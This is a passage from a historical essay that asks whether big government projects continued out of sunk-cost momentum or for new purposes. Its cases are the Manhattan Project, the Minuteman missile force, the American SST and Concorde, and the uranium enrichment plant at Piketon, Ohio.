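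Goudsmit's finding went to Groves, but some officials had already stopped talking about a race. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was telling some of them that the United States *had been* in one. Many of the scientists knew less than these officials. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Arjun Makhijani that he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Makhijani wrote about the choice of target in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1995.

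Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944. He had been unhappy there for some time but stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to a bomb, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical study. Once he learned that they had given up their project, he wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". No other scientist there resigned for that reason, and Rotblat had to keep his reasons from his colleagues. One of his biographers has suggested that he also had other motives. Rotblat thought many others stayed out of "simple curiosity" about whether the calculations would prove right.

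### Why the work went on

The project had spent $1,493 million by the end of March 1945, according to Groves (1945), *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. Spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944 (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Counting back four months at that rate gives a total of roughly $1.1 billion at the time of the Strasbourg discovery. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the total by the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, 73% of it spent on plant. About $800 million was therefore spent after the discovery, a large sum but very little by the standards of the war.

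In a comment on that article, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, cites a Pentagon figure of $288 billion for the American war effort, or about $215 million a day. By the rule for half-built projects, finishing would pay for itself if the bomb shortened the war by four days. If the bomb had only a one-in-four chance of working in time, success would have to shorten the war by about 15 days. It was far from certain to work. In mid-1944 engineers still lacked a suitable barrier for K-25, the most expensive of the uranium plants, and in April 1945 Groves was still reporting unsolved problems with one of the two bomb designs. Even so, finishing made financial sense by these figures. The calculation leaves out both the people the bombs killed and those who would have died in an invasion of Japan, so it can't show whether the United States was right to use the bombs.

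Those savings could come only from the war with Japan. Officials had been considering Japan as a target well before Strasbourg. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Later that year the project chose to adapt the B-29, a bomber never intended for Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might be used against the Japanese "after mature consideration". By the end of the year, planners had a list of targets in Japan, according to the U.S. Army's official history (1957).

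Groves exaggerated when he wrote in his April 1945 memo that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani calls the Truk discussion a "blue-sky exercise", and fear of Germany had given the project its priority over other wartime work. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, told the president in June 1943 that their emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Groves himself later told Time that in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" to order an atomic attack on Germany.

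Officials also had to worry about Congress. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had already spent $1.2 billion. His *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes growing impatience among members, who had heard rumors of waste from constituents but could learn nothing officially about a project employing 120,000 people. Representative Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told the subcommittee that the project was vital to winning the war, but his account of his meetings with the members doesn't mention a German bomb.

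Jack Madigan, a War Department official who went with Patterson to see Engel, predicted that nobody would investigate the project if it succeeded, and that if it failed "they won't investigate anything else". James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Byrnes later sat on the committee that advised President Truman to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. According to a biographer whom Makhijani cites, Byrnes wanted to "show results". The Manhattan Project's sunk costs were secret and officials feared having to explain them, whereas the senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee canal used its sunk costs as a public argument.

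Makhijani concludes that by late 1944 the project had so much momentum that nobody could have stopped it. But the war with Japan, the modest remaining cost and the fear of Congress all favored continuing, so its momentum was never tested. Stimson recalled that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard a responsible official suggest that the United States should not use the bomb. That could be a sign of momentum, but it isn't surprising during a world war. The case for using the bomb to end the war with Japan was probably enough to keep the project going, and political fear gave officials another reason to want it used quickly.

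Groves also planned to continue the program after Germany and Japan were defeated. He wrote that the United States "must maintain the leadership" in atomic energy, and he budgeted $892 million for the year ending June 1946. If the war ended before then, he expected "appreciable savings" but no shutdown.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed within weeks. American intelligence agencies then judged that the Soviet missile program had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that estimate.

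The number of Soviet missiles mattered because most American nuclear weapons were on bombers at known airfields. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's published records outlined three possible Soviet missile programs. Under the fastest, by about mid-1961 Soviet planners could count on badly damaging most American bomber bases in a single salvo.

The agencies disagreed about how many missiles to expect. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a secret government memo, lists their forecasts from the year before:

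| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Later estimate of launchers | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The Air Force, which would operate the new American land-based missiles, gave the highest forecasts, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Self-interest may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain the whole error, because even the lowest forecast for 1961 was at least twice the later estimate. The CIA history attributes the error to an "information gap of major proportions". Without good evidence of what the Soviet Union had built, analysts relied heavily on what it was able to build, much as Compton had done with Germany.

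Estimates of Soviet missile strength fell sharply over the summer of 1961. In June the official estimate was 50–100 launchers, and the version published by the CIA (1961) includes separate positions from the State Department, the Army and the Navy. A September 6 memo in the State Department records reports views ranging from "a few" to 125 and describes 50–100 as probably too high. Later that month a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to 10–25. The CIA's own 1960 forecast had been six to 15 times too high.

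Satellite photographs, intercepted communications and secret agents provided the new evidence. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, had described trouble in the Soviet missile program. According to an article on the site Weapons and Warfare, his material differed so much from expectations that at first it had little effect on the estimates. The new Corona satellite took photographs that analysts could use to check suspected missile sites one by one.

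Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union was building the weapon. By October 1963 American analysts had identified about 220 launchers, finished or under construction, according to an estimate in the State Department records. Around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in number of ICBMs. The 1960 forecasts correctly predicted a large Soviet force but got the timing wrong.

### How many Minutemen

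John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for money to double the capacity for producing Minutemen, solid-fueled missiles that could sit in underground silos, ready to launch within minutes.

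Planning for the long-term force was under way when the estimate collapsed. On September 18, 1961, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, sent in his recommendations for nuclear forces from 1963 to 1967, according to the document list in the State Department's *September 1961*. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen in late 1964, and the force reached that size in 1967. Some generals had wanted far more, including Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles and spoke of 10,000.

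White House advisers thought a few hundred missiles would be enough. In David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), McNamara agrees with them at a meeting that 450 missiles would do the same job as 950, but says he wants 950 because it is the smallest number he can take to Congress "without getting murdered". Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the classic history of the decision, also found that the number owed more to bargaining among the Air Force, the Pentagon's civilians, the White House and Congress than to any calculation of need.

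Contractors helped raise the original alarm. In 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, went to the head of the CIA to argue that its estimates were too low. He brought Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. The meeting shows that a contractor had access, but it doesn't show that contractors set the size of the Minuteman force, and Boeing, not Convair, built the Minuteman.

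The military argument for a large missile force held even without a missile gap. To deter an attack, a country needs enough missiles to retaliate after a first strike. If it wants R missiles to survive, and each of the enemy's N missiles has a probability p of destroying one silo, it needs R + pN missiles. With invented values of 400 for R and one half for p, the country needs 600 missiles against the 400 Soviet missiles that the CIA had forecast for 1963. It needs 455 against 110, roughly the number that analysts later found, so disproving the gap reduces the requirement by about a quarter.

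Silos ordered in 1961 would also still be in use at the end of the decade, when the Soviet force might be much larger. McNamara defended the buildup on these grounds in a 1967 speech in San Francisco. He said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, but that what officials knew at the time justified the 1961 decision.

The weak point in this argument is R, the amount of destruction needed to deter a government, because counting Soviet launchers by satellite can't establish it. Once the case for the Minuteman rested mainly on R, photographs of empty Soviet missile sites could do little to weaken that case.

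### Inertia or a new purpose

It can be hard to tell whether a program is continuing out of inertia or has found a new purpose, because its managers can usually offer a reason for it. Their public statements don't help much. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, officials sometimes stressed the project's origins in fear of the Nazis because that was easier to justify than what came later.

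Internal papers written before the original reason failed are better evidence. The Truk discussion took place 18 months before Goudsmit's findings at Strasbourg, so nobody invented the Japanese target to rescue the project. The idea of a missile force that could survive a first strike also predates the September 1961 estimate.

A new purpose should also change what gets built, or how much of it. The bomb project trained crews and drew up target lists for Japan. The Minuteman is a more doubtful case. Between 1960 and September 1961, the estimated number of Soviet missiles in mid-1961 fell by more than 80%, yet the planned American force did not shrink. Deterrence can explain why the United States wanted missiles in silos, but not why it wanted 1,000 of them when McNamara reportedly agreed that 450 would do. The politics of Congress and the Air Force better explains that number.

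The new reason, use against Japan, might not have been enough to start the program. The bomb's entire cost to the end of 1945 equaled about nine days of war spending, so a weapon for use against Japan would have been worth the money to anyone confident that it would work. In 1942 nobody could be confident of that, and it took the fear of Germany to get the project its priority. By late 1944 success was more likely and much of the money had been spent, so use against Japan was enough reason to finish the project.

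The most telling evidence would be a written decision, made after news that undercut the original purpose, that stated the new purpose, the remaining cost and when to stop. Groves's memo of April 1945 names Japan as the target and forecasts spending to June 1946. But it sets no stopping point, and its postwar plans are based on the work continuing.

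## The American supersonic transport and Concorde

President Kennedy set conditions for stopping the supersonic transport (SST), a federally funded airliner meant to fly faster than sound, whereas Groves had set none for the bomb project. In June 1963 Kennedy warned Congress that three problems could justify redirecting or ending the program: technical obstacles that engineers could not overcome, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the program, all three had occurred by 1969. President Nixon continued it anyway, and Congress ended it in 1971. Britain and France, which had entered the same race earlier, finished their own airliner, Concorde, after nearly all of its market had disappeared.

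### An American answer to Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would cruise at about twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union was working on its own, the Tu-144. The American government had paid for studies but hesitated to go further. On June 4, 1963, Pan American World Airways disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes. President Kennedy announced the American program the next day and asked the country to invest what was necessary "to maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft".

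The options were a weaker signal than they seemed, because they only reserved places in the delivery queue. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) brings together Cabinet papers and the memories of people who worked on the aircraft. One of them, the British official M. J. Michell, calls the options "cheap hedging devices". Kennedy's advisers also had a warning from the Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for his proposal and had found "no economic justification for an SST program".

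Kennedy capped federal spending at $750 million, or 75% of the expected cost, and left the rest to the manufacturers. Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, explains that officials wanted to discourage loose spending and find out whether the companies believed in the aircraft. Within two weeks, four aerospace companies said they probably couldn't take part on those terms. By the time Boeing won the airframe contract and General Electric the engine contract, at the end of 1966, the government had agreed to pay 90%. It also asked American airlines for $1 million for each delivery position they held. Including later reservations, the airlines put in $58.5 million.

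The companies' reluctance suggests they doubted the SST would make money. They also faced a wait of about 15 years for any profit, which would put many investors off even a good project.

### A heavier aircraft and two bad reviews

Boeing won largely because of its "swing-wing", which could change its angle in flight to suit different speeds. In October 1968 it gave up the design because the machinery was too heavy, and the FAA, the federal aviation agency that ran the program, accepted a much larger aircraft with a fixed wing. A heavier aircraft makes a stronger sonic boom, a pressure wave that sweeps a strip of ground tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route.

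| | 1963 plan | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Gross weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while accelerating (pounds per square foot) | Under 2 | 3.5 |
| Boom while cruising (pounds per square foot) | Under 1.5 | 2 |
| Price per aircraft | $10–15 million | $60–80 million |

The FAA knew how people reacted to weaker booms than these. In 1964 it exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate them, but nearly 5,000 people had filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster. Even so, many of the FAA's market forecasts assumed that the SST would fly at supersonic speed over land.

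Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in January 1969. In the first, a panel of officials found that a very high percentage of people would consider the sonic booms intolerable. Another panel concluded that the foreign threat behind the program was not materializing, because Concorde's prospects were "very much in doubt". In the second, outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Nixon went ahead with the program in September, saying that he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". Bugos thinks that the progress of Concorde, which first flew supersonically the following month, strongly influenced him. Nixon was therefore still using the race argument after his own officials had found that the rival was in trouble.

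### How Congress stopped it

Congress funds most federal programs through annual appropriations, so a program stops if it can't win a majority for the next one. This was no obstacle to the SST for most of the 1960s. Senator Warren Magnuson, from Boeing's home state of Washington, bragged in 1967 that he could have had half of the opponents' 19 votes if he had needed them. The 1969 appropriation also passed easily, although a congressman had by then forced the release of the officials' review.

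Most of the pressure that changed those votes came from outside Congress. William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory in Massachusetts, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. He ran it from home in the evenings and sent newspapers maps of the areas the booms would hit. In 1970, a congressional election year, open hearings gave expert critics a national audience. Garwin testified that an SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned that a fleet of 500 might damage the ozone layer and alter the climate. His warning was partly right at best. In later research, the water vapor in the exhaust looked less dangerous than he had suggested, and the nitrogen oxides looked more dangerous.

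Opponents also publicized what the program would cost each state. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the subcontract money each state could expect, the economist George Eads drew up another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, opposed the program. One of Magnuson's aides later said that trading votes and pressuring colleagues works only while an issue is too small to attract national attention.

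In May 1970 the House approved funding for the supersonic transport by 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. After a temporary compromise, both chambers voted against further funding in March 1971, the House by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported. The program nearly came back in May, when the House voted 201 to 195 to spend the termination money on continuing development, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51* (1971). A week later the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove the $85.3 million, also according to Voteview.

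The program had cost about $1 billion by then. Ending it took another $97.3 million, of which Boeing received $52.1 million and General Electric $33.2 million to cover the share of costs they had agreed to bear. The airlines also got back their $58.5 million, although their contracts ruled out any refund. The private partners therefore carried much less risk than the cost-sharing terms implied.

In terms of the rule for half-built projects, T, the cost of cancelling, was about $156 million. Estimates of C, the cost of completing the prototypes, ranged from $200 million to $1 billion. Finishing therefore made sense if the prototypes were worth more than about $44 million at the lowest estimate, or $844 million at the highest. Stopping was not obviously the better choice, and the case for it rested on the low value of an aircraft that few airlines could expect to fly at a profit.

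Annual votes also made funding unreliable. Bugos reports that the program at times ran month to month on contingency funds, which wasted money and made companies reluctant to commit. She concludes that the government should have committed funding up to set milestones. *The Supersonic Transport* instead blames weak scrutiny and suggests that informed critics could have ended the program between 1964 and 1968. The two views are compatible, since a program can have both unreliable funding and lenient supervisors.

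### A treaty without an exit

The Concorde agreement was a treaty of seven short articles. It committed Britain and France to share the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally, with no cost limit and no provision for withdrawal (Foreign Office, *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft*, 1963). In July 1962 the draft had covered only further feasibility studies, for which the British Treasury allowed £50,000, but by the end of November it covered design and production.

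Owen records several accounts that British ministers wanted the project to be hard to stop. Aubrey Jones, who as minister of supply proposed a joint aircraft to the French in 1959, was tired of the Treasury cancelling projects and thought an international one would be harder to cancel. Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the work on the treaty, told Christopher Benjamin, an official in his office, that with something this big "you cannot start out on the assumption that you are going to stop". Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the treaty deliberately left out a way to withdraw because the French usually backed out. Two years after the treaty, the British wanted to leave.

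The Labour government that took office in October 1964 faced an economic crisis and wanted to cut "prestige projects". Within days it announced, without first consulting the French, that it wanted to re-examine Concorde. Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, correctly told Parliament that the treaty did not provide for indemnities on termination (Hansard, 1964). But the government's law officers advised that if France sued at the International Court in The Hague, Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million. In January 1965 the government announced that it would stand by the treaty.

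France might not have sued. Senior sources later told Jenkins that the French would have given way if Britain had held out a little longer, but he couldn't verify this. Michell believed the French ministry's lawyers expected to lose. But Handel Davies, a British official who knew his French counterparts well, had no doubt that they were ready to go to court. Jenkins thought a confidential approach could have ended the project by agreement, and that the public announcement had made this much harder.

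### Does Concorde show the Concorde fallacy?

Concorde was a commercial failure. In 1962 officials expected development to cost Britain and France £150–170 million. Nick Gardner, who prepared cost estimates for the British project office, put the final development cost at £1,100 million, and the total cost to public funds exceeded £1,700 million, though part of the increase was inflation. The British and French national airlines, the only airlines to buy any, ordered nine of the 16 production aircraft and later received five that had not sold.

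Concorde is an example of the sunk cost fallacy, though, only if ministers continued *because of* what they had already spent. There is little evidence of that in the Cabinet papers. In June 1966 the Cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, told Prime Minister Harold Wilson that Concorde had reached, and perhaps passed, the point of no return. Britain had then spent only about £40 million of an expected £185 million. Trend's stated reasons for continuing were supersonic technology, the future of the aircraft industry, the legal risk and Britain's standing in Europe, and did not include the money already spent.

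The legal risk mattered so much because lawyers expected the court to make Britain compensate France for the extra cost of finishing Concorde alone, which was roughly Britain's own share of the remaining bill. The expected damages therefore rose with the estimated cost of finishing, and leaving would have saved Britain almost nothing.

In January 1968 the Cabinet considered the figures. Cancellation would save around £200 million, but Britain might owe France as much as £200 million in damages and would owe British firms about £50 million in cancellation charges. If p is the chance that France would sue and win the full amount, stopping would cost £50 million plus p × £200 million, while finishing would cost £200 million minus the value of the aircraft to Britain. Even if Concorde was worth nothing, stopping was cheaper only if p was below 75%. The Attorney-General expected Britain to lose,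 so on that advice continuing was reasonable. If Michell was right about the French lawyers, p may have been below 50%, though ministers didn't have that information. Stopping would then have been better unless Concorde was worth at least £50 million.

The treaty is a weaker explanation for later events. In 1968 the two governments agreed on terms that in effect defined a "fundamental change" of circumstances, which might make withdrawal lawful. By early 1974 a joint committee of officials had concluded that this change had occurred, because the market had almost disappeared. British officials still feared a lawsuit, but in July Wilson and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, took 15 minutes to agree to finish the 16 aircraft. Concorde had strong support by then. At a mass meeting near Bristol, Tony Benn, the responsible minister and a local member of Parliament, received a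 note that read, "your job depends on us and we depend on you". Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, recalled that more than 90% of French opinion opposed cancellation.

The best evidence for the sunk cost fallacy is Michell's memory of a constant feeling that all would be well "if we could only just get over the next hump". That feeling could have been escalation of commitment or ordinary optimism about the remaining cost. It probably made continuing easier, but the treaty and later the workforce seem to have mattered more.

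Ministers also had reasons for backing Concorde that weren't in the sales forecasts. Britain hoped to join the European Economic Community and to keep an aircraft industry that could compete with America's. When the Cabinet approved Concorde in 1962, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan reportedly said, "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone". Gardner says no economic appraisal ever gave Concorde a chance of recovering its development cost, so it never had a sound business case.

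Concorde did little for the first aim. France vetoed British membership, and Trend remarked in 1967 that continuing with the aircraft had not softened French opposition. The industrial results are harder to judge. Sir Philip Jones, who ran the British side of the program in the early 1970s, thought Concorde had made Britain's part in Airbus, the European project for a large subsonic airliner, a much lower priority. The British government left Airbus in 1969 and stayed out for ten years. John McEnery, another former official, disagreed about the cause. He pointed out that France had worked on both aircraft, while Britain had delayed and split its money between aircraft and engines.

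Jones recalled that British ministers reviewed Concorde every three to six months, more often than Congress voted on the SST. But if ministers couldn't agree, Concorde continued, whereas the SST ended unless both chambers of Congress approved more money. The reviews may also have done harm. Benjamin, who later joined the Concorde project team, wondered whether keeping the options open had delayed Concorde until most airlines had chosen the Boeing 747. Trend concluded that future agreements of this kind should have a cost ceiling that would let the partners reconsider.

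### After the United States left the race

In his *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971), Nixon called the Senate's decision not to fund the supersonic transport (SST) a severe blow to tens of thousands of workers and to America's "continued leadership position in the aerospace industry". The Transportation Department had projected that without an American SST, the US balance of payments would be $72 billion worse through 1990, partly because airlines would import Concordes.

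Pan American gave up its options on Concorde in January 1973, and the rest of the aircraft's world market collapsed. Owen writes that the end of the American program had already hurt Concorde's prospects. One likely reason is that airlines had reserved both aircraft mainly out of fear that their competitors would fly them, and this fear eased when one of them was canceled. The race had partly sustained itself, since Pan American's options on Concorde had prompted the American program.

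The United States also had a better product in the Boeing 747, which had 196 orders by May 1969, almost two years before the SST vote. The lasting European challenge to Boeing came from Airbus, whose aircraft were slower than Concorde and much cheaper to run. Those who warned about lost leadership were right that Europe could become a serious rival, but they expected it to win with supersonic aircraft. More money for the SST would not have prevented Airbus's rise, and it might have taken engineers away from subsonic designs.

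This outcome doesn't show that leaving a race is generally safe. The United States lost little because supersonic airliners were worth little to airlines and because it already led in the aircraft they wanted. If supersonic travel had been cheap and quiet, a country that stopped in 1971 could have spent decades catching up. Before the vote, officials had some evidence about the aircraft's commercial prospects, including the 1969 finding that Concorde was in doubt and the small share of the cost that companies would accept. The warning about falling behind would have deserved more weight if Boeing and the airlines had been willing to pay for most of the aircraft. After Congress withdrew funding, some backers tried to continue with private money but could not interest enough airlines, manufacturers or lenders.

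## Uranium enrichment at Piketon, Ohio, 1952–2025

The supersonic transport depended on annual funding from Congress, which could end it by refusing to provide more. The federal uranium business at Piketon, a village in southern Ohio where developers now plan an AI campus, rested on several separate commitments. The government twice planned more enrichment capacity there than it turned out to need. It canceled a half-built plant in a single day in 1985, but it had to keep paying for electricity it didn't use. In 2025, Ohio households were still covering losses at two coal plants from the original project.

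### A weapons plant and two coal plants

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, slightly for most power reactors and a great deal for bombs. During the Korean War the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons program, expanded production and in 1952 chose Piketon for a third enrichment plant. Like the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky, the Piketon plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and takes enormous amounts of electricity.

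Private utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) that October to supply the power. It built two coal plants, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, with a combined capacity of about 2,400 megawatts. The commission signed a 25-year contract for the power.

The contract outlasted the military need for enriched uranium. By 1964 the country had so much that President Johnson announced a 25% cut in production. But utilities were ordering nuclear reactors and needed fuel, so from 1969 the government enriched uranium for utilities at home and abroad. The new Energy Department took over this business in 1977.

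### Demand that never arrived

By 1974 the commission had sold all the enrichment it could produce and stopped taking orders. Congress authorized another plant at Piketon in December 1975. The plant was originally going to use gaseous diffusion, but in 1977 President Carter chose gas centrifuges, machines that separate uranium by spinning it at high speed. Centrifuges use about 5% as much electricity as diffusion, and the government could install them in stages as demand grew. Construction of the Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant began in 1979. The design had eight buildings for tens of thousands of machines.

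Demand was already falling short of the forecasts. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units, a measure of the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes. In December 1975 officials expected to sell 40.6 million units in 1982. They had cut that forecast to 28.5 million by April 1978 and to 15.1 million by August 1981. Meanwhile the department was completing a $1.5 billion upgrade that would let the three existing plants produce 27 million units a year.

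These figures come from *Issues Concerning The Department Of Energy's Justification For Building The Gas Centrifuge* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office). The report gives two main reasons for the decline. American utilities had ordered more than 200 reactors by the mid-1970s, but by 1982 they had canceled 61 and had ordered none since 1978. The Soviet Union and two European consortia had also started selling enrichment, which cut the American share of the foreign market outside the communist countries from nearly all to about 35%.

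Around 1980, when demand alone no longer justified the plant, the department began to argue that the plant would also lower costs in the long run, improve the trade balance and help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, since foreign customers had to accept American safeguards. It now wanted to build the plant even if the forecast demand didn't appear.

### What the auditors found

The department expected to have spent about $1.2 billion on the $7 billion project by the end of fiscal 1982. The auditors concluded that the country didn't need the project. The department forecast that by 2000 it would be supplying reactors with a combined capacity of 266 gigawatts, or roughly 266 large reactors. The existing plants could supply enough for 240 gigawatts.

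GAO checked the forecast reactor by reactor and sent questionnaires to the department's customers. It removed 12 gigawatts of reactors that utilities had canceled or put off indefinitely, 20 gigawatts of American reactors not yet ordered, and 17 gigawatts of foreign demand from customers unsure about buying. That left 217 gigawatts, with a low estimate of 184 after removing another 33 gigawatts of doubtful demand. The existing enrichment plants could meet either level of demand.

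The financial comparison was much closer. At 217 gigawatts, providing enrichment for 31 years would cost $59.5 billion in present value with the centrifuge plant and $58.7 billion without it. GAO warned against reading much into a gap of 1.3%. The result also depended on the discount rate, which sets how heavily costs in later years count. The department used 10%. At 5%, which GAO considered more appropriate, building the plant would save $400 million, but a 10% overrun in construction and operating costs would turn that into a loss of $340 million. The department's computer model also had errors, and the main document explaining its mathematics was a magazine article almost 13 years old.

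A new technology could also make the centrifuges obsolete. The department was developing "advanced isotope separation", the leading version of which used lasers, and hoped to have a full-size plant in the mid-1990s. If that worked, the centrifuge plant would be uneconomical at the demand GAO expected. If it failed, the centrifuge plant would be clearly worth building at 217 gigawatts and slightly worth building at 184. GAO thought the government could wait, because a new enrichment plant took about 10 years to build and a new reactor took 12 to 14, so any revival in demand would show up in reactor orders early enough for the government to respond.

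Building in stages offered less protection than Carter's decision had suggested. Finishing only the first two buildings would bring the total cost to $3.7 billion, over half the price of the full plant, for one-sixth of its initial planned output. The cost was so high because designers had sized the support facilities for eight buildings. Enrichment in this smaller plant would cost $266 per unit, compared with about $87 in the old plants. GAO therefore advised Congress to treat a decision to complete the first stage as a commitment to build the whole plant.

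The department estimated that finishing the plant would cost another $5.8 billion. Stopping altogether would cost about $692 million, made up of about $350 million in termination charges and $342 million in outstanding bills. Assuming no salvage value, finishing made sense only if the completed plant would be worth more than the difference between the two, about $5.1 billion.

### The fear of being priced out

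The department replied in August 1982 that without the new plant the United States would price itself out of the enrichment market. GAO's *Issues Concerning The Department Of Energy's Justification For Building The Gas Centrifuge* (1983) sets out this reply and the auditors' response. The department conceded that demand would probably be close to 217 gigawatts, and that its own 1980 study had found it cheapest to cancel the centrifuges and wait for the advanced technology. But nobody had yet shown that this technology would work on a commercial scale, and the department didn't want to depend on it.

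This was a reasonable argument for insurance, but finishing the plant would take $5.5 billion in new appropriations. A contract the department had just signed with Egypt and ten other foreign contracts it had identified as possible would bring in about $4.5 billion over 30 years. The department also argued that enrichment revenue would pay for construction, so the plant would add nothing to the national debt. GAO answered that the Treasury could use the same revenue to reduce the deficit.

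The department was right that price would matter. By 1989 European producers were willing to undercut its price of $117 per unit, and department officials believed the Soviet Union was offering American utilities $60 to $65, according to GAO's *Some Impacts of Proposed Legislation on DOE's Program* (1989). It is much less clear that the centrifuge plant would have solved the problem. The department had expected the plant to produce at about $81 per unit in 1983 dollars, not far below the $87.50 at the old plants, although it thought rising electricity prices would widen the gap. Even at $81, the department could not have matched the Soviet offers without selling at a loss.

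### Cancellation and the write-off

On June 5, 1985, the Energy Secretary canceled the centrifuge plant and ended all work on the technology. The Oak Ridge plant went on standby. Officials were already planning to defer the centrifuge project, and the three old plants were running at about 40% of capacity.

GAO's *Opportunity to Improve Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996) gives the final spending on the plant as $2.8 billion, so the department spent more than half of the money after fiscal 1982. According to the same report, the department ran 80 major projects between 1980 and 1996, completed 15, and ended 31 early after spending more than $10 billion on them. GAO partly blames annual funding, which exposed each project to cancellation every year and caused delays that raised costs. A government can therefore waste money on large projects by starting too many and funding them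 too unevenly to finish, as well as by making long commitments.

The Atomic Energy Act required the department to charge its customers prices that would recover the government's costs over a reasonable period, and in 1982 the department had planned to charge utilities for the plant over 25 years. After canceling the plant, it left the cost out of its prices. GAO's *DOE Uranium Enrichment Activity Financial Statements* (1986) lists about $4.9 billion in write-offs, of which $1.2 billion was for unused capacity at the older plants and $3.7 billion was for the centrifuge project and Oak Ridge together. GAO (1985) had put the centrifuge share at up to $3.5 billion, which is more than the $2.8 billion spent, probably because it includes interest that the government charged itself on the investment.

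Keith Fultz, a GAO official, told Congress that the department had made these write-offs "without legal authority". But in *The Future of DOE's Uranium Enrichment Program*, Fultz (1988) also accepted that customers would never pay the full amount. Unrecovered costs had reached about $9 billion by then, and the department said no price would recover them over the next ten years unless Congress required American utilities to buy from it. If it had raised prices, too many utilities would have switched to other suppliers. GAO had therefore recommended changing the law so that the department could write off unproductive assets. Taxpayers bore most of the loss, as well as a share of the roughly $775 million needed to secure the Oak Ridge plant and clean up the abandoned centrifuge facilities.

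Later events make the cancellation look less wise than it did in 1985. The laser program ended in 1999 without producing a commercial plant, while centrifuges became the standard technology worldwide. According to GAO's 1982 analysis, the centrifuge plant would have been the cheaper choice if the lasers failed. The department still had far more capacity than customers, so this doesn't show that it should have finished the plant on schedule. But it could have stopped construction and continued the centrifuge research, which would have kept centrifuges available as a backup at a much lower cost. In 2023, Centrus began enriching uranium at Piketon with a small set of centrifuges in a building from the canceled project.

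### Paying for electricity nobody used

The department bought power for the enrichment plants from three suppliers under long-term take-or-pay contracts, so it paid for the capacity it reserved even if it used less. OVEC supplied Piketon. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, supplied Oak Ridge and Paducah, and Electric Energy, a smaller private company, also supplied Paducah.

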